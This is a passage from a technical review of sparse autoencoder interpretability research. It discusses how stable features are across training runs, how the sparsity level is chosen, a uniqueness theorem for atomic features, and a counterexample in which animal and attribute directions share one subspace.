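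The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

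By this test the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents have clear meanings. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE is only 0.10. A researcher who trained only that other SAE could have missed this latent.

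Earlier results were more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training robust across two seeds, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Much of the difference seems to come from the type of SAE. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on one layer of GPT-2, calling a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. With the older penalty on the sum of coefficients and about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable. With a newer design that keeps the 64 largest coefficients, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. But the older design explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared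 with 89% for the newer one.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with k = 64 to study the unstable latents. These were active less often than stable latents, and their descriptions more often mentioned surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

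The unstable directions from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues think that the data determine this region but not the individual directions within it. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability. In GPT-2, however, the shared region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents, which is far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The researchers don't claim that the mechanism explains every unstable latent.

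If this explanation is right, it is a mistake to ask which run found the true features in such a region. The runs would all identify the same region, and a researcher could confidently report it without assigning meanings to individual directions.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading when the runs share initial weights or a random seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) credits shared initial weights for the stability of archetypal SAEs, which anchor dictionary directions to the data. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed.

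### Whether a badly chosen sparsity level is to blame

One defence of SAEs is that researchers have been training them with the wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that each layer has a correct L0, and that an SAE with too few active latents will mix features that tend to occur together. In one experiment, they generated data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time and one that tended to occur with each of the other four. They initialized an SAE with the correct directions but limited its average L0 to 1.8. Training then added a component of that feature to each of the other four directions.

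This happens because an SAE with too few active latents can't represent every active feature. If a latent's direction includes part of another feature that often occurs with its own, the reconstruction recovers some of what is missing. In a larger test, with 11 features active on average and an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed L0 would have rejected the correct dictionary.

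Directions that mix features overlap more, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions. In their artificial data, this matched the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was at roughly 200, where the latents were also best at predicting named concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the curve is sometimes nearly flat around its minimum, so the method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

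The evidence so far suggests that SAEs trained with different seeds agree less at higher L0, although one might expect the opposite if most SAEs are too sparse. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement as k increased, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a close match in each of two other runs. The stable share fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

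At k = 256, 69% of the latents were never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. But 256 may be far above the correct L0 for this layer of Pythia-70M, which has just 512 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso predict bad dictionaries when L0 is too high as well as when it is too low. A fairer test would measure agreement between seeds at the L0 their method selects for the same model. Lim and colleagues also gave every run the same data in the same order, as did the other two seed studies, and they note that this probably makes latents easier to match.

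Even with the correct L0, SAEs may not recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real text, the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. But three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main experiments had fewer features than dimensions, which is a much easier problem.

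These artificial data were built from a definitive set of features, and the SAEs still missed most of them. Disagreement between trained dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that real networks have no such set. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points can lead to different solutions.

### Scores that near-random directions can reach

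Korznikov and colleagues also asked whether the usual scores for SAEs could show that a dictionary had found the network's own features. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with versions whose dictionary directions could barely move. In one version the directions stayed fixed at random values. In others, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 or 0.95 with its random starting point. The encoders trained freely in all of these. With an L0 of 160, the scores were as follows:

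| Dictionary directions | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Cosine with random start at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Cosine with random start at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed at random values | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. In the editing test, a successful swap of latents between Paris and Tokyo changes the model's output so that Paris is in Japan but people there still speak French. Descriptions of the latents were also nearly as accurate for the 0.8 version (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90).

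The bound of 0.8 still lets a direction change substantially during training. A unit-length direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So 36% of its squared length is free to fit the data, compared with about 10% at a cosine of 0.95. The descriptions' accuracy is also less surprising than the other scores, because they predict when a latent is active, which depends on the freely trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

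The restricted SAEs were not quite as good as the fully trained ones. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the other two tests. Still, an SAE can evidently do well on the concept and editing tests without directions that match the network's features. Among 73,728 latents, some will track almost any broad concept. At a later layer of the same model, all versions, including the fully trained one, had editing scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish them. The defence based on L0 doesn't help much here, because the results were similar when the researchers raised L0 to 225, close to the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for this layer.

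Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. Researchers who report one of these scores should also report the score for near-random directions, because only the difference is evidence that training found the right directions.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stable latents in the real model therefore reflect something the network learned. They may still be the wrong latents, because the sparsity penalty favors absorption in every run. For example, two runs can agree on a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short".

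## A theory in which the smallest sparse dictionary is unique

Trained dictionaries disagree with one another, but a network could still have one definitive set of features that training only partly finds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for such a set in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Starting from the dictionary assumption, they prove that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary can describe a network's activation vectors exactly while being both small and sparse. They call its members atomic features, or atoms. They also work out which atoms an SAE should find if it is too small to contain them all, which gives them predictions to test on real models.

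### What the theory assumes

The first part of the theory's single postulate is the dictionary assumption, f(x) = Az(x) for every text x. Here f(x) is the activation vector, the columns of the matrix A are the M unit-length feature directions, and z(x) lists the feature values. These values are never negative, and at most K of them are positive on any one text. M can be much larger than d, the number of dimensions of f(x).

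There is some direct evidence that activations add up like this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Across ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels was no better than the baseline. But the sample is small, and a result for two objects in a picture may not hold for all the features in a layer.

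The postulate also requires the directions to be sufficiently different from one another. There must be a constant γ between 0 and 1 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

Under the lower restricted isometry property, a combination of at most 2K directions can't cancel out almost completely. The limit is 2K because if two texts each have at most K active features, the difference between their lists of feature values has at most 2K nonzero entries. Different lists therefore always give different activation vectors, so the vector determines the feature values.

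This already rules out several kinds of redundancy. Any 2K of the directions must be linearly independent, so if K is at least 2, a dictionary can't contain two directions and their sum. No two directions can have a cosine above 1 − γ², which is 0.75 if γ is 0.5. Nor can two directions be exactly opposite, as some were in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. An SAE needs such a pair to represent any variable that can be positive or negative, because its coefficients can't be negative. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists these pairs among the obstacles to proving that an SAE's dictionary is unique.

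Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability, even if there are far more of them than dimensions. But a trained network's directions aren't random and probably overlap heavily. Barez and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a language model is fine-tuned together with an SAE whose directions are forced to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are features of the fine-tuned model, not the original. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a separate theory of atoms that also relies on a restricted isometry property but measures overlap with a modified inner product.

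### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem also requires the texts to be varied enough, a condition that Peng and colleagues call richness. For any K features, their values on the texts where no other feature is active must not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If K is 2, every pair of features must occur together without any others, and the ratio between their values must not be limited to finitely many numbers.

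Suppose that two features always have equal values. Their sum always points along the direction v halfway between them, so a dictionary that contains only v can reconstruct it just as well. Any other pair of directions tilted by equal angles to either side of v can too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this construction to prove that infinitely many SAEs perfectly reconstruct activation vectors that all lie along one line.

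The richness condition is hard to satisfy. Features that are either present or absent fail it, because the ratio between their values is always the same. With 131,072 atoms and up to 128 active at once, there would be more than 10⁴³⁹ combinations of 128 atoms, and each would need its own texts. The theorem therefore describes an idealized network. The results about trained dictionaries need far fewer combinations.

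Peng and colleagues compare the atomic dictionary with a rival that has m directions, at most k of them active on any text. The rival must satisfy the lower restricted isometry property too. They call it efficient if at least one of the following is true:

- it has the same size and the same limit on active features (m = M and k = K);
- it uses fewer active features (k < K), whatever its size;
- it is smaller and uses less than twice as many active features (m < M and k < 2K).

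By Theorem 1, any efficient rival that reproduces every activation vector exactly must be the atomic dictionary with its features in a different order. So no exact dictionary has a limit lower than K, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them. With 100,000 atoms and at most 50 active, for example, an exact dictionary with even one fewer direction would need a limit of at least 100. Earlier theorems compared only dictionaries with the same size and the same K.

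The number of active features needed, k, usually rises much further as the dictionary shrinks. For almost every choice of atomic directions, Peng and colleagues prove that k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M, as long as the smaller dictionary still has more directions than the space has dimensions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller would need more than 300 active features on some texts.

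They illustrate the idea with a vocabulary. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word each time you describe the scene. But to describe a tree on its own, you now need another word, such as "nosidewalk", and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Your vocabulary is as large as that of someone who uses "sidewalk" and "tree", and your description of the tree is longer. The argument depends on trees sometimes occurring without sidewalks, which the richness condition ensures.

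K limits the length of the longest description, not the average length, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier case in which adding the sum of two features shortened the average code.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the subspaces that each dictionary can reach.

1. Take any K atoms. The rival has only finitely many groups of k directions, and richness prevents finitely many smaller pieces from covering the subspace that the K atoms span. One group must therefore span all of it, so k is at least K.
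2. Suppose that m = M and k = K. Each group of K atoms then spans exactly the same subspace as some group of K rival directions. If K is 2, the "cat" and "happy" directions span one plane, and the "cat" and "question" directions span another. The planes cross along the "cat" line, so the rival must have a direction along that line too. The same argument works for every atom.
3. Suppose that k is less than 2K. Link each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to 2K atoms is linearly independent, so it has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Any group of up to K atoms has links to at most 2K − 1 rival directions. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts about small groups imply that every group of atoms, however large, has links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Hall's marriage theorem, a result about pairing up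 two sets, then gives each atom a rival direction of its own, so m is at least M.

Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final statements, and verified the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so there is little doubt about the mathematics. The proofs do not show that a real network satisfies the postulate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against it.

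### Which atoms a small SAE should find

An SAE is probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and it only approximates the activations. The recovery principle covers this case. Suppose an SAE has m directions and allows K active latents, and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Let pᵢ be the share of texts on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The SAE then recovers every atom for which

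pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that one of the SAE's directions is close to the atom's direction, and that the corresponding latent is active on nearly the same texts. The texts must also let the atoms be told apart: whenever one atom is active, any other given atom must have at least some fixed chance of being inactive.

As an SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more atoms. Common atoms that appear in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts.

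The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m, so an SAE with 10,000 latents is sure to find on the order of 100. SAEs trained on simulated data did much better. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. With the correct k, about 94% to 96% of the latents in smaller SAEs had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger one. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained missed most of the true directions, but on a harder problem, with more directions per dimension and more of them active at once. The principle also assumes that training reaches a nearly optimal dictionary, which may not happen.

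### Parents and children

"Pet" and "dog" violate these conditions because "dog" is never active without "pet". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that hierarchical concepts like these can support substantially different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. They show that a large enough SAE has a latent for each parent and each child, and that each latent is active on nearly the same texts as its concept.

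This version doesn't promise the right directions, because of a simple identity. Let z_p and z_c be the values of the parent and child, and let a_p and a_c be their directions. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

For example, let "pet" have direction (1, 0) and value 1, and let "dog" have direction (0, 1) and value 2. The activation vector is (1, 2). With λ = 1, the coefficient of "pet" becomes 3 and the direction of "dog" becomes (−1, 1), and 3·(1, 0) + 2·(−1, 1) is still (1, 2). Both features are active on the same texts as before, so the activations don't determine which direction belongs to "dog". But steering a model by adding the "dog" direction would lower "pet" if λ = 1 and leave it unchanged if λ = 0.

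The identity also holds for unrelated features, but some texts could then need K + 1 active features. If "dog" could occur without "pet", for example, the new "dog" direction would need the "pet" direction to correct it. Theorem 1 classifies the resulting dictionary as inefficient but doesn't exclude it. That dictionary is the same size as the atomic one and has a slightly longer description.

A negative λ would move part of the parent's contribution into the child. If both values are equal and λ = −1, the parent's coefficient becomes zero and the child's direction becomes a_c + a_p, which is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child's value can be much larger than the parent's, in which case the parent's coefficient would become negative on some texts. That assumption is doubtful for a feature such as "starts with S", which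 is either present or not.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can find similar texts by comparing vectors. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. The SAEs kept the k largest coefficients, with k = 32 for sizes up to 4,096, 64 for larger sizes up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. The researchers counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction only one match.

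In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. The shares were lower at other sizes, such as 49% and 39% at 32,768 latents. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

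A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for testing a theory about exact directions. If a and b are perpendicular atoms, the merged direction (a + b)/√2 has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for either. Comparing activation patterns avoids this problem. When a match required a correlation of at least 0.7, the persistent share at 4,096 latents was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

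These results are consistent with the studies of random seeds. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAEs with a different seed, 87% of the directions matched at 4,096 latents but only 54.5% at 32,768. In the theory's terms, the extra latents in a large SAE are mostly for rare atoms, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

To test whether the features depend on the training texts, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. One pair of mixtures separated datasets with Wikipedia text from those without, another pair divided the datasets at random, and the fifth mixture contained everything. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across mixtures. They compared these with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At most 15% of the components matched, and the median was 1%. This suggests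 that the overlap isn't just a result of similar data, but principal components are a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate them when the data vary almost equally along several directions.

The two embedding models had less in common. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest SAEs had a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 did. An earlier version of the paper, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, listed shared features across models as a separate prediction. The theorem doesn't require shared features, because each network could have its own atoms.

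Peng and colleagues tested the hierarchical principle on three sets of hierarchical labels: the first one or two letters of 200,000 words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. They chose the best single latent for each label on half of the data and scored it on the other half. Average scores at every level of the three hierarchies were highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Larger SAEs would probably score somewhat better even without atoms, because they have more latents to choose from.

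Parent features also faded and then returned. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" was active on test words with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Here k changes along with size. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller SAEs with k = 128, the parent no longer faded, and they concluded that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That conclusion agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about L0, but it makes the parent's return weak evidence for an effect of size. The higher k also reduced persistence in five of six comparisons, for instance from 72.6% to 58.7% for the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents. The theorem uses the same K for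 every size, so a single setting should have worked for both predictions.

The choice of k may explain why earlier work suggested the opposite. Shi and colleagues cite average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in wide, sparse dictionaries. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, but that matters only if k is too small to leave any spare.

Even if the largest SAEs contain the atoms, they still have redundancy. In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent was active on at least 70% of the texts that activated a narrower one, including "food" with "potatoes" and "potatoes" with "hash browns". The theory rules out some linear dependence among directions, but it allows one feature's presence to imply another's.

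### Splitting as a change from molecules to atoms

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with "molecules", learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular atoms, and every text about a pet has the value 1 for "pet" and for either "cat" or "dog". The best dictionary depends on how many directions the SAE has available for these three atoms.

| Directions available | Learned directions, before scaling | Active on a cat text | Squared error |
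|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2·pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

A dictionary with one direction has a latent that is active on every pet text, a dictionary with two doesn't, and a dictionary with three does. But in this example the dictionary of two molecules is exact, and it is smaller and sparser than the dictionary of atoms, so the atoms have no advantage. They become worthwhile only if their values vary separately. A text with "pet" at 1 and "cat" at 2 is not a multiple of pet + cat, so the molecule can't represent it alone. The hierarchical recovery principle assumes this kind of variation.

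The researchers looked for molecules in real SAEs by reconstructing a small SAE's directions from those of the largest SAE. One of the small SAE's 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. Its direction was mostly a mixture of the largest SAE's latents for the word "transform", the franchise, change in general and electrical transformers. Directions for related word beginnings also overlapped less in the largest SAE, with a median cosine of 0.008, compared with 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents. These results fit the account, but they rely on treating the largest SAE's latents as atoms, and whether they are atoms is part of the question.

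Leask and colleagues found the reverse, that latents in a large SAE were partly sums of simpler ones, as in the Einstein example. Peng and colleagues argue that a large SAE can still learn molecules if its k is too low. They give this explanation for the cluster of San Francisco landmarks near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in one of Anthropic's SAEs, and predict that such clusters will largely disappear when SAEs have enough latents and a high enough k. Someone could test this directly by training SAEs with several values of k on the same language model.

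### What the theorem leaves open

Some concepts, such as colours and dates, seem to lie along curves. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how SAEs represent such a curve using a moderate number of latents, some of which neighbouring points share. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated values of ordinary features can produce a curve, and they recover curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. Their results show that curves are compatible with atoms, but not that the network builds curves from atoms.

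A larger gap is that the theorem covers how a network writes its activation vectors but not what later layers read from them. Suppose a network writes "cat" and "happy" along two directions, and every later circuit reads along a third direction whose dot product with each is 1. The circuits get only the sum of the two values, never either value alone. The theorem would still count "cat" and "happy" as the atoms and would not count the sum as an atom.

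The postulate guarantees only that some procedure, possibly nonlinear, can recover the atoms' values. It doesn't ensure linear accessibility, which Garg and colleagues treat as a separate claim.

Embedding models are a poor place to study how later layers use representations, because their vectors are the final output. They may also be a favourable case for stability, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents stable across seeds increased with depth in GPT-2. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, the activation vectors that pass from layer to layer inside a language model. Nobody seems to have published such a test or a reply to the paper.

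## An example in which the network's features cannot form one dictionary

Bushnaq's counterexample to the dictionary assumption starts with the circuits that read the activation vector, which Peng and colleagues' theorem leaves out.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Suppose a language model has 1,000 features for animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot. Each feature is a single number that is zero on most texts, and a circuit can approximately recover it by projecting the activation vector onto that animal's direction. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the layer's activation space. Fifty attribute directions, such as those for size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace. Each animal's direction is therefore a fixed weighted sum of attribute directions, and the model represents an elephant by giving the attributes the values that elephants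 have.

The model's later computation uses both the animal directions and the attribute directions. Some circuits store facts about particular animals and read the elephant or parrot direction. Others apply rules about attributes, such as that a furry animal in the room may cause problems for people with allergies, and read the furriness direction. Some circuits that read attributes don't involve animals, because the model also uses the size direction for houses and economies.

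Let x be the part of the activation vector that lies in this subspace. Write zᵢ and uᵢ for the value and direction of animal i, and sⱼ and wⱼ for the value and direction of attribute j. Then

x = Σ zᵢuᵢ, summed over the 1,000 animals, and also

x = Σ sⱼwⱼ, summed over the 50 attributes.

Adding the two sums gives 2x, so the activation vector x is not the sum of all 1,050 feature directions weighted by their features' values. Each feature is still a single number that a circuit can read by projection. In Garg and colleagues' terms, each group alone has both linear representation and linear accessibility, while the two groups together have only linear accessibility.

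The animal readouts are approximate because superposition causes interference. If the directions were random, a text about elephants would typically give a readout of about 1/√50, or 0.14, in absolute value for any other animal, and a few of the other 999 readouts would exceed 0.4. A circuit with a threshold of, say, 0.7 could filter them out.

### The arithmetic in two dimensions

An example with two attributes and one animal shows the problem. Suppose size has the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. Elephants aren't very furry, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple. On a text about an elephant, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the elephant direction gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, a size circuit gets 0.8 and a furriness circuit gets 0.6.

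If a dictionary used these three readouts as its coefficients, it would rebuild the vector as (1.6, 1.2), which is twice its actual length. The table shows three sets of coefficients that rebuild it exactly.

| Direction | What a circuit reads | Elephant alone | Attributes alone | All three at half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Size | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Furriness | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

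A dictionary can contain all three directions, but Bushnaq argues that its coefficients can't all equal the numbers that the circuits read, whatever encoder chooses them. In this example, every exact reconstruction has the coefficients t for elephant, 0.8(1 − t) for size and 0.6(1 − t) for furriness, for some number t. The elephant coefficient is right only if t = 1, but the other two are right only if t = 0.

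A sparse autoencoder with these three latents would use the elephant latent alone rather than the half-size version, because the sparsity penalty favours a small sum of coefficients. That sum is t + 1.4(1 − t), which is smallest, for t between 0 and 1, when t = 1. The size latent would then be active on a text about a large house, whose vector might be (1, 0), but inactive on a text about an elephant, although a size circuit reads 0.8 there. Chanin and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real dictionaries, where the latent for "starts with S" was inactive on "short".

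The half-size version has a different fault. To explain why the elephant circuit got a readout of 1, a researcher would multiply each coefficient by the overlap between that direction and the elephant direction:

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 1.

Half of the credit goes to size and furriness, although the circuit reads only one variable. Similarly, the size circuit's readout of 0.8 splits into 0.4 from size and 0.4 from elephant. The credits add up to the correct total in both cases, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

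Letting each text use whichever features describe it most briefly doesn't avoid this, because a researcher would still need to work out separately what each circuit reads. The natural description of an unusually large elephant, with the vector (1, 0.6), is "elephant, plus a bit of size", with coefficients 1 and 0.2. This description is exact, but on this text the size circuit reads 1, the elephant circuit reads 1.16, and the furriness circuit reads 0.6, although furriness isn't in the description. Bushnaq accepts the odd consequence that the model would treat a cute rabbit as slightly cuter than the word "cute" alone implies, and compares it to the way human associations work.

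### What happens to a causal graph

Bushnaq's example also shows how much a graph of the model's computation depends on which features serve as its nodes.

| Nodes in the graph | Edges into a circuit that reads "elephant" | Edges into a circuit that reads "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 animals | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 50 attributes | 50 | 1 |
| All 1,050 at half size | 51 | up to 1,001 |

These counts ignore the small overlaps between different animals. With animals as nodes, the circuits for animal facts look simple, but a circuit that uses size has a small edge from almost every animal, and these edges matter only in combination. Using attributes as nodes makes the size circuit look simple but the animal circuits look complicated. Bushnaq gives the example of a circuit that strengthens an association with rainbows when a text mentions both space and a cat. With attributes as nodes, this circuit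 would have about fifty edges from features such as size and furriness, and nothing in the graph would show that together they represent a cat.

Suppose the layer feeds one circuit for each of the 1,050 features. The graph has about 51,000 edges if the nodes are animals, about 50,000 if they are attributes, and about 101,000 if they are both, each at half size. It would have 1,050 if each circuit had an edge only from the variable it reads. Putting every feature in one dictionary therefore gives the graph about twice as many edges as leaving out either group.

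A graph for a single text hides part of the problem. If the text mentions only an elephant and the nodes are animals, the size circuit has a single edge, from "elephant", which looks like a satisfying explanation. For other texts, the edge comes from "parrot" or "house". A researcher would have to compare many graphs to notice that these edges carry the same variable.

### The kind of redundancy involved

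The animal features and the attribute features each reconstruct the same vector, so adding both reconstructions gives twice that vector. The full set of features is also linearly dependent, and some attributes behave like parent features, since size has a value whenever an elephant is present, but neither fact causes the doubling.

A researcher could restore the dictionary assumption by discarding one group of features. The result would be better by the usual criteria, with fewer latents and no double counting, but it would lack variables that some of the circuits use.

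The uniqueness theorem also does not select a group of features that suits every circuit. Suppose that each text mentions at most one animal, and that no two animal directions are too close together. Every vector can then be described with one active animal feature, while describing it with attributes may take all fifty. Under Peng and colleagues' conditions, the animals would be the atoms, and no equally sparse dictionary could replace them. The allergy circuit would still read furriness. It is a further question whether "elephant" should count as a basic unit when the attributes determine its value, but a circuit reads that value either way.

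### The network that draws animals

An earlier version of the argument involves a network that draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers summarize the request in fifty variables, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers use only these variables to work out the shapes. If someone sets the variables by hand to suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns and its first thirty layers couldn't produce those settings.

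A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". No circuit in those layers uses a "giraffe" feature, so it would be wrong to conclude from these latents that the network packs a huge number of animal concepts into a small space. The latents appear because the requests fall into kinds, which is a fact about the data. A broader version of the argument suggests that sparse latents are generally the wrong place to look, because good summary variables can take any combination of values and so tend to be active together. Temperature and volume, for example, are useful for describing a gas partly because neither determines the other.

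A reply in the same discussion accepted the point about the drawing network but argued that language models are different. The drawing network has only one task, so its fifty variables are always in use. A language model can do a vast number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. It doesn't need to draw an animal of a certain height while parsing a Latin subjunctive and a piece of code. The variables for each task may be dense while the model does that task, but they are zero the rest of the time, so they are sparse over the data as a whole. On this view, the autoencoder should separate the tasks without changing the variables within each one.

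The reply conceded that the sparsity penalty discourages this, since one active latent for "giraffe" incurs a smaller penalty than fifty active attributes. But a limited dictionary size favors attributes. If a layer handled 100 tasks like the animal one, it would take 5,000 latents to represent all the attributes and 100,000 to represent all the individual cases. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has room for the attributes but not for all the cases, so it might keep the attributes.

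That is a fair answer for the drawing network, but it depends on the autoencoder's settings. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has room for all 100,000 cases, which removes most of the pressure to keep the attributes. Many autoencoders also allow fewer than 100 latents to be active at once, so representing one animal by its fifty attributes would use more than half of them. Whether training finds the network's variables would then depend on the dictionary size and sparsity the researcher chooses.

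The reply doesn't resolve the later example. The drawing network uses only one group of variables, and the question is whether the autoencoder will find it. In the later example the circuits use both groups, so an autoencoder that keeps the fifty attributes makes the circuits for animal facts hard to follow, and one that keeps the animals makes the attribute circuits hard to follow. The division into tasks also works less well in the later example, because a text about the economy and a text about elephants share the size direction.

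### Whether trained models do this

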